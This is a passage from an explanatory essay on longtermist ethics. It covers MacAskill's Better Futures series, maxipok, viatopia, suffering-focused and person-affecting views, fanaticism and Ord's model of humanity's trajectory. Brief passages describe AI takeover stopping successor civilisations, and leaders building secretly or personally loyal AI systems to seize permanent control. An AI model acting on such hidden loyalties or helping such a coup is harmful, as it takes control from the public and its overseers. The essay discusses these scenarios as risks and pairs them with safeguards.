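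The correlation could also go the other way. If computers can produce much more from the same hardware than anyone has yet managed, AI may become dangerous faster, but the best futures may also be better. MacAskill and Trammell think the first argument is stronger, though they call this debatable. They also think that if only humans died out, another species on Earth would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. That makes it less valuable to prevent a pandemic that kills only humans, but it is less relevant to an AI takeover, because the AI could stop any successor from arising.

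### A narrow target

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill defend low figures for F, though 10% may seem too low for a world that has survived its worst dangers. They argue that only a narrow range of likely futures is close to the best. They measure a future's value by comparing it with a gamble. A future is worth 50% of the best feasible one if getting it for certain is as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction.

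Their view is hard to accept on this measure, as they admit. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025) returns to the free, peaceful world of a hundred billion happy people, and compares getting it for certain with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. Their intuitions strongly favour the certain utopia, which implies that it is worth well over 10% as much as the best feasible future. They conclude that these intuitions are mistaken.

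One reason to improve the futures in which we survive is that people often don't notice moral catastrophes while living through them. For most of history since farming began, people lived with wrongs such as slavery and the subjugation of women, and even the victims often didn't see these as wrong. Today, farms keep tens of billions of animals a year in misery, and this suffering may cancel out most or all of the gains in human welfare. People who don't care about animals may see a catastrophe elsewhere. An opponent of abortion might point to the more than 70 million abortions a year, and a socialist might point to extreme inequality. All of these people can think that the world has lost much of the value it could have had, though they disagree about why.

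Becoming richer wouldn't settle such questions, and new technology would raise more of them. If people own digital minds as they now own software, those minds might have much worse lives than they could have had. If digital minds get the vote, they could soon outnumber humans and run society, which would be a disaster if human values are especially important. Population size poses a similar problem, because no choice is safe on every reasonable view. A small population of very happy people would waste almost all of the future's potential value if total wellbeing is what matters, while a vast population of short, mildly happy lives could be worse than nothing if a life adds value only above some minimum level of wellbeing.

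Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future might be a product of many such factors. Suppose a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors. The average score is 0.78, but the product is only 0.021. Raising the 0.03 to 0.9 would raise the product to 0.64, while raising the 0.87 to 1 would raise it only to 0.024.

They also consider a future whose value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average value is then 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. One future in a thousand reaches about 0.48, and only about 1.5% reach 0.24.

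This result depends on how low each factor can fall and on multiplying the factors together. If no factor could fall below 0.5, the average value would be about 0.24, eight times as high. If the factors were averaged instead of multiplied, the average value would be 0.5. Moorhouse and MacAskill support multiplying them by analogy with individual lives, since severe depression can spoil a life that is otherwise going very well. The analogy makes it plausible that some flaws are ruinous, but not that each of a dozen different moral mistakes would ruin the future.

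They also ask which moral theories would make a near-best future easy to reach. If value grows in proportion to resources, a near-best future requires using nearly all available resources in nearly the best way. Putting an upper limit on value makes near-best futures easier to reach only under some conditions. If good and bad things have separate limits, then on one natural model, using even one part in 10²² of all resources for bad things keeps the future below half the best possible value. Subtracting bad from good before applying the limit makes near-best futures easier to reach, but then a tiny shift in the balance of good and bad can turn a future no better than extinction into a near-best one.

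Moorhouse and MacAskill note in their Forethought essay on convergence that people can still hit a narrow target if they aim for it. The argument for a low F therefore also depends on their doubts about convergence and trade.

### If great futures are this fragile

Carl Shulman, who has written widely on AI and the long-term future, objected in the comments on MacAskill and finm's post that if value depends on a great many factors, fixing one still leaves many others wrong. A future on course for a ten-billionth of the best value could become ten times better and still reach only a billionth. Shulman thinks far more is at stake in worlds where people tend to get things right, perhaps because they reason and bargain well. He would rather protect those worlds from disruptions such as a permanent dictator with strange whims.

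Suppose there is only a 1% chance that we live in such a world, and that its future would be worth 50% of the best. A one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of losing that future is then worth five billionths of the best future, while the tenfold improvement in the fragile world is worth less than one billionth.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws the opposite conclusion from the same model. With hundreds of factors, the average future might be worth 10⁻²⁰ of the best one, so improving it could be more important than survival even if progress were extremely difficult. But this again confuses the size of the problem with the value of working on it, because a person who can fix only a few of several hundred factors will hardly ever bring the future close to the best one.

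MacAskill replied to Shulman that the objection works if there are 100 factors but perhaps not if there are five. People could also focus on cases where society has got all but one thing right, or try to improve many factors together. Moorhouse added that value can rise a great deal if the factors become more correlated. In the five-factor model, the average value is 1/32 if the factors are independent and 1/6 if they always rise and fall together, even though each factor has the same average in both cases.

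This implies that it can be better for one person to make all the important decisions than for many people to share them, because one person might get everything right. MacAskill acknowledges this uncomfortable consequence in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), but warns against taking it as a reason to seek power. People are bad at judging whether they would use power well, and they usually achieve more by pursuing things that others also want. They also have less to gain from seeking power than it seems. In his example, people's values never converge, and someone spends a lifetime increasing their share of power a hundredfold, from one billionth. The future they get is still worth only about a millionth of what they could achieve with all the power.

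### Separating two kinds of impact

An action can affect both survival and the value of surviving futures. MacAskill and Assadi separate the two effects in their paper on maxipok for Forethought. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if people avoid it, with catastrophe worth 0. The subscript b stands for a baseline in which someone wastes their time or money, and x stands for the action. The change in expected value is:

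(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

They call the first term existential impact and the second trajectory impact. Suppose an action raises the chance of survival from 80% to 81% and the value of surviving futures from 10 to 11. Its existential impact is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, and its trajectory impact is 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. Together they raise expected value by 0.91, from 8 to 8.91.

The two effects can also have opposite signs, as with the strong world government that removes a 1% risk of extinction but makes the future 5% worse. If the future is otherwise worth 100, the existential impact is 0.01 × 100 = 1, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The net loss is 4 points, or about 4% of expected value. If the risk of extinction were above 5%, the government would be worth having. Someone who follows maxipok counts only the existential impact, so they would accept the government even if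 the risk were one in a million.

The arithmetic is clearly correct, and the formula shows which two quantities to compare, but a real government would be much less certain of their values. It might have a rough estimate of the risk from bioweapons, but the effect of less diversity over millions of years would be much harder to estimate.

### Grand challenges

MacAskill and Assadi propose that people who care about the long-term future should work on "grand challenges", which are events where people's choices raise or lower the expected value of the future by 0.1% or more. Their examples include the rights of digital beings, the governance of space and the institutions in place when advanced AI arrives. Serious extinction risks also qualify.

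This threshold is much lower than Greaves's for a eucatastrophe. Doubling expected value would take almost 700 successive gains of 0.1%. In MacAskill's main example, raising F from 10% to 12.5% is as good as removing a 20% risk of catastrophe, but it increases expected value by only a quarter. Someone looking only for eucatastrophes would ignore it. They might also miss gradual changes that involve no single event, such as a slow improvement in how governments treat people outside their borders.

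MacAskill's view therefore covers the medium-sized gains that maxipok and the search for eucatastrophes both leave out, but this makes the category very broad. A person with one career can't work on everything that might change the future by 0.1%, so they still have to compare the options by how much they could achieve on each.

### Viatopia

Nobody knows what the best feasible future would be like, so aiming for it directly would be risky. MacAskill proposes aiming instead for viatopia, a state of society from which people can guide themselves to a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He mentioned the idea only briefly in *Better Futures*, suggesting that such a society would have very low existential risk, many moral views, many possible futures still open, and careful ways of making major decisions.

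MacAskill developed the idea of viatopia in Forethought's *Viatopia* (January 2026). Viatopia is an intermediate stage for society rather than a final destination. He compares it to a good education for a teenager who doesn't yet know what to do in life. He and Ord had earlier proposed a "long reflection", a safe period in which people work out what a flourishing society would be. He now treats that as one possible form of viatopia.

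The essay contrasts viatopia with utopias, which later generations usually find appalling, and with Kelly's protopia, in which people solve the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks protopia gives too little guidance during a transition to superintelligence, when many huge problems may arrive at once. He borrows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", such as health and freedom, which people want whatever else they want. A society might have primary goods too, including scientific knowledge, material abundance, very low catastrophic risk and the ability to avoid war. MacAskill adds conditions that help a society choose its direction, such as debates in which better arguments tend to win and enough stability to protect these arrangements.

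Aiming for this gives people more direction than aiming for a world that gets a little better every year, and it gives them less to impose on one another than aiming for a utopia. But the list doesn't settle the hardest choices, such as MacAskill's question of whether to speed up AI to cure diseases and create abundance or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. His list includes both abundance and low risk, so someone who accepts all of it still has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. He presents the list as provisional and leaves a concrete description to later essays.

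Reaching viatopia could be a eucatastrophe. If the expected value of the future is currently 8% of the value of the best feasible future, and would be 60% in viatopia, then reaching viatopia unexpectedly would multiply expected value by more than seven. People could also get there through many small reforms, none of which would count as a eucatastrophe.

### What people could do

MacAskill says that the case for his view depends on the concrete actions it recommends. In his Forethought essay on how to make the future better, he lists many such actions and warns that many of them may prove misguided or even harmful. Several aim to stop a small group from using advanced AI to take permanent control. Leaders could build AI systems loyal to them personally, give AI loyalties that nobody can detect, or keep the most powerful systems for themselves. Possible safeguards include AI that obeys the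 law and refuses to help with coups, security that limits even senior executives' access, and rules that require armies to buy AI from several suppliers.

Other proposals would postpone decisions that people are not yet wise enough to make. Major laws and institutions could expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years. More recently, Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began with interim agreements. These helped bring in countries other than the United States, and the permanent agreements came into force about nine years later. Early rules on AI rights or resources in space could likewise be explicitly temporary.

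MacAskill also wants people to work out what values AI should have, how societies should treat digital minds and how AI could help people reason and make collective decisions. His list includes preventing wars and pandemics that would kill billions but leave survivors, because a traumatised world might be less democratic and cooperative. Many people already work to prevent such disasters for other reasons.

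Some of MacAskill's proposals conflict. He suggests speeding up AI development in democracies to stop autocracies from dominating, but also slowing AI progress in general. Giving one country a clear lead might allow it to slow down safely, but would also concentrate power. He recognises these dangers and prefers versions that spread power among companies or allied countries.

### Can anyone make a difference?

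MacAskill calls tractability the strongest argument against his view. Flourishing is hard to promote partly for the same reasons it is neglected. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills them all by 0.1 percentage points. Hardly anyone feels as strongly about whether people in thousands of years will make a subtle moral mistake. This lack of concern leaves more good opportunities untouched, but also makes it harder to persuade anyone to take them.

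In a comment on MacAskill's post introducing the series, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah questions whether the desire to survive will attract as much attention to existential risk as MacAskill expects. Shah says that people normally fail to act with foresight, and notes that they spend more on local sports teams than on research into ageing. If people don't act on their desire to survive, survival may stay neglected too, and working on flourishing would lose part of its advantage.

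Forethought's supplement gives further reasons for pessimism. One foundation can stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic, but rules for space or AI rights usually need governments to agree. Some of these issues will become urgent only after AI has begun to transform the world, when early work may be out of date and AI systems could do much of the research. New fields also take years to produce results. In August 2025, MacAskill and Trammell thought the most neglected work looked better if AI able to do most human work was at least three years away, in 2028 or later.

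Their reasons for optimism begin with a rough calculation. If doubling the resources spent on a typical problem solves 10% of it, then each doubling solves only 1% of a problem that is ten times less tractable. Solving 10% of the harder problem would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources. They think few problems are much harder than that unless they are impossible in principle or nobody has any idea how to start. But improving the world over millions of years is not a typical problem, so this reasoning may not apply to it.

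MacAskill and Trammell put more weight on history. About a decade earlier, work on AI takeover and engineered pandemics seemed nearly hopeless, with few jobs and little to fund, and they were sceptical of it too. Research and new organisations changed that. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because people working on those dangers could appeal to the widespread wish not to die, and MacAskill says that flourishing lacks comparable support. A participant in a forum debate, *Discussion Thread* (2025), suspected that improving the future is not much harder than preventing extinction, since much of the work on AI risk does both.

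Commenters on MacAskill's post also disagreed about which goal is safer to pursue. One pointed out that survival is good only if the future is good, whereas a better future is better by definition. Ben West replied that this advantage disappears when someone has to choose a specific project. Giving digital beings rights might protect them from harm, but it might also end human control almost at once if they vastly outnumbered humans. By comparison, preventing extinction looks like one of the more reliable ways to help. MacAskill agreed that any particular project to promote flourishing might turn out badly.

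*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* raises a similar objection about prediction. A space treaty signed now might block a better one written later with the help of superintelligence. Using AI to guide moral reflection could be a grave mistake if morality depends on a moral sense that AI lacks. Even if an action has permanent effects, someone still has to show that they are likely to be good. Temporary agreements partly answer the worry about treaties, because later generations can replace them, but they don't help with irreversible changes.

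MacAskill and Trammell recommend a mixture of work on survival and flourishing, with each person's choice often depending on their skills. Because the new field still has few good openings, they advise many people to build up skills or savings first. That advice makes sense if the field has decades to grow, but much less sense if the most important decisions are only a few years away.

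## Reasons to give the upside less weight

MacAskill and the defenders of maxipok disagree about what to work on, but both think a vast, flourishing future would be worth far more than a small one. Many people reject that premise, some because they think preventing misery matters much more than adding happiness, and others because they think creating a happy person does no one any good. On either view, some of the events Greaves lists as possible eucatastrophes add little value or even make things worse.

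### Putting suffering first

In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding (2020) argues that reducing suffering should take priority. One chapter is titled "Creating Happiness at the Price of Suffering Is Wrong", and another treats happiness as the absence of suffering. If happiness is the absence of suffering, an empty planet already has no suffering to remove, so filling it with happy people doesn't improve it.

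Someone who accepts that happiness has value can still reach a similar conclusion about the future. Suppose that 99% of future people are happy and 1% live in torment, and that each tormented life cancels out 100 happy ones. The balance for every hundred people is then 99 − 100 = −1, so the future is slightly worse than nothing, and a civilisation a trillion times larger is a trillion times worse. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* calls a case like this the "Astronomical Atrocity Problem" and asks whether any amount of good could outweigh the extreme and constant suffering of trillions of beings, even if they were a small minority.

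Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows how a few plausible principles lead to the conclusion that no amount of happiness can make up for some depths of suffering. The first principle is that some number of lives of unbroken agony would be worse than any number of lives that are only just worse than not existing. Rhys Southan's *Summary: The weight of suffering* explains that this leads to the stronger claim that one sufficiently terrible life is worse than any number of mildly bad ones, if we can compare any two populations, "worse than" is transitive, and people who exist either way don't affect the comparison.

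The second principle is that enough mildly bad lives can outweigh any number of happy lives. However many mildly bad lives that takes, one terrible life is worse than all of them, so one terrible life outweighs any number of happy lives.

Mogensen finds this conclusion hard to believe, mainly because it seems to make human extinction desirable. But the threshold for a terrible life could be so extreme that no one ever reaches it. People might also have reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on adding up lives, such as the meaning its survival gives to what they do now.

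Even if we deny that we can always compare two populations, the remaining principles still imply that some number of terrible lives would outweigh any amount of happiness. If that number were 10 billion, a future of 10²⁴ people would reach it even if only one person in a hundred trillion had such a life.

If enough mildly bad lives can outweigh any amount of happiness, it could be better for all sentient life to end, because most lives may be mildly bad. Most wild animals die soon after birth, and the pain of dying may outweigh whatever was good in so short a life. One way to avoid this conclusion is to hold that some lives are so good that even one of them can outweigh any number of mildly bad lives.

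For people who prioritize reducing suffering, a shift in values that made cruelty unthinkable would be the clearest eucatastrophe. Escape from a lasting tyranny would usually count too, because it would free people from misery. But it could make things worse if the free society then spread through space and created more suffering than the tyranny would have. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that, on some of these views, settling other star systems would be a moral catastrophe however they were divided, and the best outcome might be to keep most of the reachable universe as a nature reserve. Aligned superintelligence might abolish suffering on Earth, or it might carry out its makers' wishes using vast numbers of digital minds whose suffering the makers never noticed.

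### Counting only people who exist anyway

Person-affecting views hold that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. On these views, people who never exist don't miss anything, so a larger population of happy people is not a gain in itself. Many who hold these views still think it is bad to create a miserable person, because someone then has to live that life.

With this addition, escape from a lasting tyranny keeps most of its value, since it prevents many miserable lives. The escape loses much of its value on stricter views, which count only people who exist or will exist whatever we do. Even small changes affect who is born later, as in Greaves's example of helping a stranger across the road, and the fall of a regime is a very large one. Within a few generations, a free world and an enslaved one would contain entirely different people, so freedom would not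 be better for any of them.

Person-affecting views have trouble explaining how creating someone can be neutral. Suppose that adding Ann to the world makes it neither better nor worse, whether her life is fairly happy or very happy. If "neither better nor worse" means "equally good", then both worlds with Ann are as good as the world without her, and so as good as each other, even though one is plainly better for her. Defenders can reply that a world with Ann and a world without her can't be compared. But then they can't say that a vast happy population is worth no more than a small one, only that the two can't be compared.

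As with settling space, people who hold these views have a reason to want new technology sooner. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would either kill them all or let them live for 1,400 years. The gamble lengthens their lives on average if its chance of success is above about 3%. Bostrom also models cases where each extra year is worth less than the last and where safety work gradually lowers the risk, and he still finds that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

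Success would give people 35 times as many years as they now expect, so it could be a eucatastrophe even on a person-affecting stance that ignores everyone born later. But by the same arithmetic, it would be worth killing 97% of people today so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would accept. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but he thinks it might be part of a more plausible view and so worth studying separately.

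### A ceiling on goodness but no floor under badness

Another reason to discount the upside is that goodness may have an upper limit, as in one of the defences of maxipok. In the same Forethought paper, MacAskill and Assadi argue that badness has no matching limit. They imagine an "Infernotopia", in which all the solar system's resources support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering.

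Suppose Infernotopia is on its way and someone can build a machine that might stop it. If the machine works, civilisation ends painlessly before the suffering starts. If it fails, ten times as many beings suffer. Someone who thinks that ten times as many victims is ten times as bad should use the machine only if it has more than a 90% chance of working. But if there were a limit to how bad a future could be, and the original Infernotopia had almost reached it, the extra victims would hardly matter, and even a tiny chance of success would justify the risk. MacAskill and Assadi find that very implausible, since it always seems possible to make a hell twice as bad by making it much bigger.

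If there is a limit to how good the future can be but no limit to how bad it can be, the size of the universe is a reason to fear the future. There are roughly 10²² star systems within reach. Suppose a wonderful society around one star is worth 1, which is close to the limit, and a hell around one star is worth −1. Wonderful societies around every star would be worth only a little more than 1, but hells around every star would be worth −10²². If the chance of the worst case is one in 10²⁰ and the future is otherwise good, its expected value is about 1 − 100 = −99.

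On these assumptions, humanity's survival is bad in expectation, and promoting extinction might be one of the best things anyone could do. MacAskill and Assadi present this as an objection to putting a ceiling on value, and they don't recommend acting on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that even someone who accepted the assumptions might not favour extinction, because aliens might then settle our part of the universe and be more likely than humans to fill it with suffering.

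Someone who accepted that value has a ceiling but no floor would also count very different events as eucatastrophes. Turning one good solar system into 10²² of them would add almost nothing. Cutting the chance of the worst case from one in 10²⁰ to one in 10²¹ would raise expected value from about −99 to −9, though nobody could measure probabilities that small.

### How much extra weight suffering deserves

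In draft work on how to act when unsure which moral view is right, MacAskill suggests that suffering should count about 4 to 10 times as much as happiness. If the two are equally intense, a future is then good on balance only if suffering makes up less than 20% of the happiness and suffering combined at a weight of 4, or less than about 9% at a weight of 10.

He also expects people to miss opportunities to create good things more often than they create bad ones. He notes that reliable ways to reduce the risk of astronomical suffering are so hard to find that many people who work on it have decided they are "clueless". He therefore suspects that working on the upside is usually the higher priority, although he is "far from certain".

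The weight given to bad outcomes matters most when a small part of the future goes badly. Suppose groups spend 1% of all resources on carrying out threats against each other, in whatever way causes the most harm, and everything else goes perfectly. If good and bad count equally, the value of the future falls from 100 to 98. It falls to 89 if bad counts ten times as much, and to −1 if bad counts a hundred times as much. So MacAskill's conclusion holds even with a fair amount of suffering at his own weights, but a weight ten times higher could reverse it.

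His estimate comes from spreading confidence over several views, so it won't persuade someone who is sure that no amount of happiness can outweigh torture. For someone who is unsure, the result still depends on how they put those views on a common scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with two options. The safe option has a 5% chance of the best feasible future, a 90% chance of an ordinary utopia in our solar system and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70% chance of the best feasible future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. The table shows how both options score under three views, using the values they suggest and assuming the dystopia is the worst feasible future.

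| View | Safe option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|
| No low limit on good or bad | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Low limits on both | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Low limit on good only | 0.77 | −999.3 |

These scores assume that the difference in value between the best feasible future and extinction is the same on all three views. Someone who finds the views equally plausible and averages them gets 0.53 for the safe option and −333 for the ambitious one. But perhaps the dystopia should instead be equally bad on the first and third views, since on both its badness grows in proportion to its size. That change multiplies every score in the first row by 10,000. The averages become about 167 for the safe option and 1,667 for the ambitious one, so the ambitious option now scores much higher. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't claim to know which scale is right.

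### Not knowing whether the future is good

The arguments so far assume that people can at least roughly estimate how much happiness and suffering the future will contain. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint, questions this. Estimates of how bad extinction would be often assume that people will otherwise have good lives for between 100 million and 10 billion years, but in Philip Tetlock's study of political and economic forecasts, experts' accuracy fell towards chance within five years. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that the course of history is unpredictable in principle because it depends on what people discover, and nobody can know a future discovery in advance without already having made it.

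The strong form of the preprint's argument is that we know nothing about whether the distant future will be good or bad on balance. For every possible utopia there is an equally plausible dystopia, so we should give good and bad futures the same probability. Their values then cancel, and the expected value of the long-term future is zero. Preventing extinction is still worthwhile, but only for the sake of people alive today.

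The preprint applies this to a proposal to spend $250 billion on health systems, which would reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its current level. The original analysis assumed that extinction would mean losing 10¹⁶ years of life, all of them good. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, at 50 years each, reduces this to 4 × 10¹¹, which makes each year of life saved 25,000 times as expensive. The proposal originally beat the best global health charities, which save a year of life for about $100, on five of six estimates, but after this change it beat them on only one.

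The preprint then examines how confident someone must be in a good future before the proposal beats the charities again. It considers 100 possible futures, ranging from one in which every year of life saved is good to one in which every year is bad. The model starts with all of them equally likely and gradually shifts probability towards the good ones. The proposal beats the charities on four of the six estimates once good futures have a probability of 50.1%.

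That figure is so close to 50% because the future is so large. If the probability of a good future is 50.1%, good years exceed bad ones on average by about 0.1% of 10¹⁶, or 10¹³ years, which is 25 times the years at stake for people alive today. If the future population is much smaller, a probability slightly above 50% is not enough to outweigh the years at stake for people alive today.

The result doesn't help someone who is clueless, because they can't tell 50.1% from 49.9%. At 49.9%, the model gives an equally large expected loss from saving humanity. But the symmetry behind the 50% estimate is doubtful. Many people try to make the world better by their own standards and very few try to make it as bad as possible, which is some reason to expect more utopias than dystopias. Tetlock's experts failed to predict specific events, but people who can't do that can still be right that others will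 generally try to avoid misery. This reason for optimism is weaker where the victims have no say, as with farmed animals.

Not knowing whether the future will be good or bad on balance also reduces the value of some gains more than others. It removes most of the value of keeping humanity alive, but escaping a cruel regime that would otherwise be permanent would be a gain even if the future stayed bad on balance. However, Greaves's test of doubling the future's expected value doesn't work if that value starts at zero, because doubling it still gives zero.

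### Tiny chances of enormous gains

A reader of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report worried on LessWrong that an unlikely outcome with a huge value would distort any measure based on expectations. Suppose the future is almost certain to be worth 100 but has a one-in-a-million chance of being worth a billion. The tiny chance adds 1,000, so expected value is about 1,100. An event that removes the chance lowers expected value by 91%, and one that triples it raises expected value to about 3,100. By the usual thresholds, the first event is an existential catastrophe and the second is a eucatastrophe, though almost certainly neither will change how the future turns out.

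Philosophers call a view fanatical if it implies that a tiny chance of something good enough is better than a guarantee of something very good. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, people can have the solar-system utopia for certain, or take a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and otherwise go extinct. Suppose a near-best future fills 10²² star systems, each as good as the utopia. If value grows in proportion to size, the gamble has an expected value of 10¹⁷ utopias, yet hardly anyone would take it.

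One response is to put a ceiling on value. If no future can be worth more than 100, a one-in-a-million chance can add at most 0.0001. But if badness has no floor, a very unlikely loss can still outweigh everything else. The Infernotopia argument, in which a one-in-10²⁰ chance of a huge loss makes survival bad, is an example of this fanaticism about losses.

Another response is to ignore any probability below some threshold, such as one in a million, but then the result depends on how finely a risk is divided. For example, a one-in-ten-thousand chance that a comet hits the Earth can be divided by date and place into a thousand chances of one in ten million. Anyone who ignored each of these would ignore the whole risk.

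Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have described a paradox in which every response is hard to accept. Suppose you start with a future that is certain and worth 1. You can exchange it for a 99% chance of one worth 10, then for about a 98% chance of one worth 100, and so on, each time giving up a hundredth of the remaining chance for a prize ten times as large. Each exchange looks reasonable, but after a thousand of them the chance of getting anything is about 0.004%. Someone who accepts them all is fanatical, while someone who refuses one must say that, at that point, even a vastly larger prize isn't worth a slightly lower chance. The only other option is to give up transitivity, by saying that each exchange is an improvement but the last gamble is no better than the certain future.

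Moorhouse and MacAskill mention a more modest option: agree that the gamble has more expected value, but hold that taking it is wrong. They still think something is wrong with rating the gamble so highly. Sandberg avoids that rating by comparing whole probability distributions. His method ranks neither option above the other, because the gamble has a better chance of an enormous future and the utopia has a better chance of a good one.

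### Whose eucatastrophe?

People who settle all these questions for themselves and state their values clearly will still disagree, and can work against each other. Commenters in the LessWrong thread pointed out that moving everyone's mind onto computers would be survival to some people and extinction to others, and that a new world war might look like good news to someone who thought it would bring on the Rapture. Likewise, some people hope to turn the universe into a nature reserve, which would seem an almost total waste to anyone who thinks a planet of flourishing lives is better than bare rock.

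The dispute over Bostrom's paper shows that people can disagree about whether the same decision is a gain or a danger. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing towards superintelligence, and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Accepting a high risk may be reasonable for someone who counts only the lives of people now alive, but for someone who also counts everyone who could come later, it puts nearly all the value there is at risk.

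Rivals can also make the world more dangerous for everyone. Suppose that two groups each value their own victory at 100, the other's at 10, a compromise at 70 and extinction at 0. If they cooperate, the risk of extinction is 5%, so each expects 66.5. If both race for victory with equal chances, haste raises the risk to 30%, and each expects 0.7 × 55 = 38.5. Both would therefore prefer cooperation to a race. But if only one group races, the risk of extinction is 15%, and that group has a 90% chance of winning if humanity survives. It then expects about 77, while the other expects about 16. Each group therefore has a reason to race whatever the other does.

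Moorhouse and MacAskill hope that superintelligence will make unbreakable contracts possible, which would remove this temptation. But such contracts would come too late to stop a race to build superintelligence, so people would have to rely on inspections and treaties until then. It is easier to cooperate with people who would be satisfied with relatively few resources, like the group content with the Milky Way, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think that others should make sure such people get what they want.

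Aiming for an open-ended condition also gives people less to fight over than a blueprint does. People who want very different futures could all support Forethought's viatopia, because it leaves the final destination undecided. But people who put suffering first can object to keeping every option open, because one of those options is spreading misery across the galaxies. Supporters could answer that a wise society would decide against settling space if that turned out to be wrong. This answer only covers futures in which wise people are in charge, and people who put suffering first are most afraid of the other futures. A better offer would be a binding ban on extreme suffering, agreed before anyone settles space and enforced wherever people go. Most other groups would give up very little by accepting it, since few of them want anyone tortured.

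## How lasting gains compare with preventing catastrophe

Even people who agree on which futures are good have to choose between working on permanent improvements and reducing the risk of catastrophe. MacAskill's 36-to-1 ratio compares complete solutions to the two problems, but most projects make only a small difference to either, so the ratio doesn't settle the choice. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), works out what small differences are worth.

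### The area under the curve

Ord draws humanity's future as a curve. Its height at time t, written v(t), is the value of humanity at that moment, measured per year. For a classical utilitarian, this would be all the happiness at that time minus all the suffering. The curve stops after T years, when humanity's future ends. The total value of the future, V, is the area under the curve, which equals the average height v̄ multiplied by the duration:

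V = v̄ × T

If humanity lasts another million years and the average year is worth eight times as much as this one, the whole future is worth eight million times as much as this year. On a graph of each year's value over time, the value of changing the future is the area between the old curve and the new one.

The model works for any theory that assigns value to particular times and adds it up, and the theory can count art, knowledge or equality as well as happiness. The value of one period can't depend on what happens in others, so the model excludes views based on the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. It also excludes a ceiling on the total wellbeing of all history, which was one of the defences of maxipok. Ord gives distant years the same weight as near ones, since he sees no reason to care less about people because they live later.

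### Four ways to change the curve

An advancement shifts the whole curve to the left. Science, technology, politics and morals all get, say, a year ahead and stay there. A speed-up squeezes the curve horizontally, so people achieve in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010.

The other two changes are vertical. Ord's "gain", which might more clearly be called a fixed gain, raises the value of every later moment by the same amount. Saving a species from extinction is an example, if the species' value is proportional to how long it survives. An enhancement multiplies the value of every later moment by the same factor, as better moral values might if they guided all later decisions.

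The table gives Ord's formulas, where v₀ is humanity's value per year today and vₑ is its value per year at the end. The last column is an added example in which v₀ is 1, the average is 8, vₑ is 10 and humanity lasts a million years, so the whole future is worth 8 million.

| Change | New curve | Value added | Grows with | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement by a years, fixed end date | v(t + a) | (vₑ − v₀) × a | height | 1 year: +9 |
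| Advancement by a years, end date moves | v(t + a) | −v₀ × a | neither | 1 year: −1 |
| Speed-up by a factor s, fixed end date | v(s × t) | (vₑ − v̄) × (1 − 1/s) × T | both | 1%: +19,800 |
| Speed-up by a factor s, end date moves | v(s × t) | −v̄ × (1 − 1/s) × T | both | 1%: −79,200 |
| Fixed gain of g per year | v(t) + g | g × T | duration | 0.01: +10,000 |
| Enhancement by a factor m | m × v(t) | (m − 1) × v̄ × T | both | 1%: +80,000 |

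A longer future doesn't make an advancement more valuable, even though its effect lasts for the whole future, because it only swaps one year at the start for one year at the end. If humanity lasted a billion years instead of a million, with the same levels of value per year, a one-year advancement with a fixed end date would still add 9 units of value, while a 1% enhancement would add 80 million.

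Ord models existential risk as a single danger at the start of the curve that would leave the future worth nothing. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% multiplies expected value by 81/80, or 1.0125, so it is worth as much as a permanent enhancement of 1.25%. The value of each scales with the height and duration of the curve, so someone choosing between them doesn't need to know how good the future will be or how long it will last.

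That isn't true of advancements. In the example, getting a year ahead adds 9 to a future worth 8 million, or about one part in a million, so it is worth about as much as multiplying the chance of survival by 1.000001. Ord thinks a year's advancement might take about a year of work by everyone alive, and that the tiny improvement in survival looks much more achievable. Bostrom makes the same kind of calculation when he compares delay with extinction. Getting full automation forty years early is also an advancement, which is why it added so little to a million-year future.

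Advancements would be worth much more if value grew exponentially until the end. At 2% growth a year, being a year ahead would make every future year 2% better, which is worth as much as raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81.6%. But 2% growth for ten thousand years would multiply value by about 10⁸⁶, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Ord suggests that physical limits would eventually slow growth to roughly the cube of time, as people spread outwards through space.

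### If progress also brings the end closer

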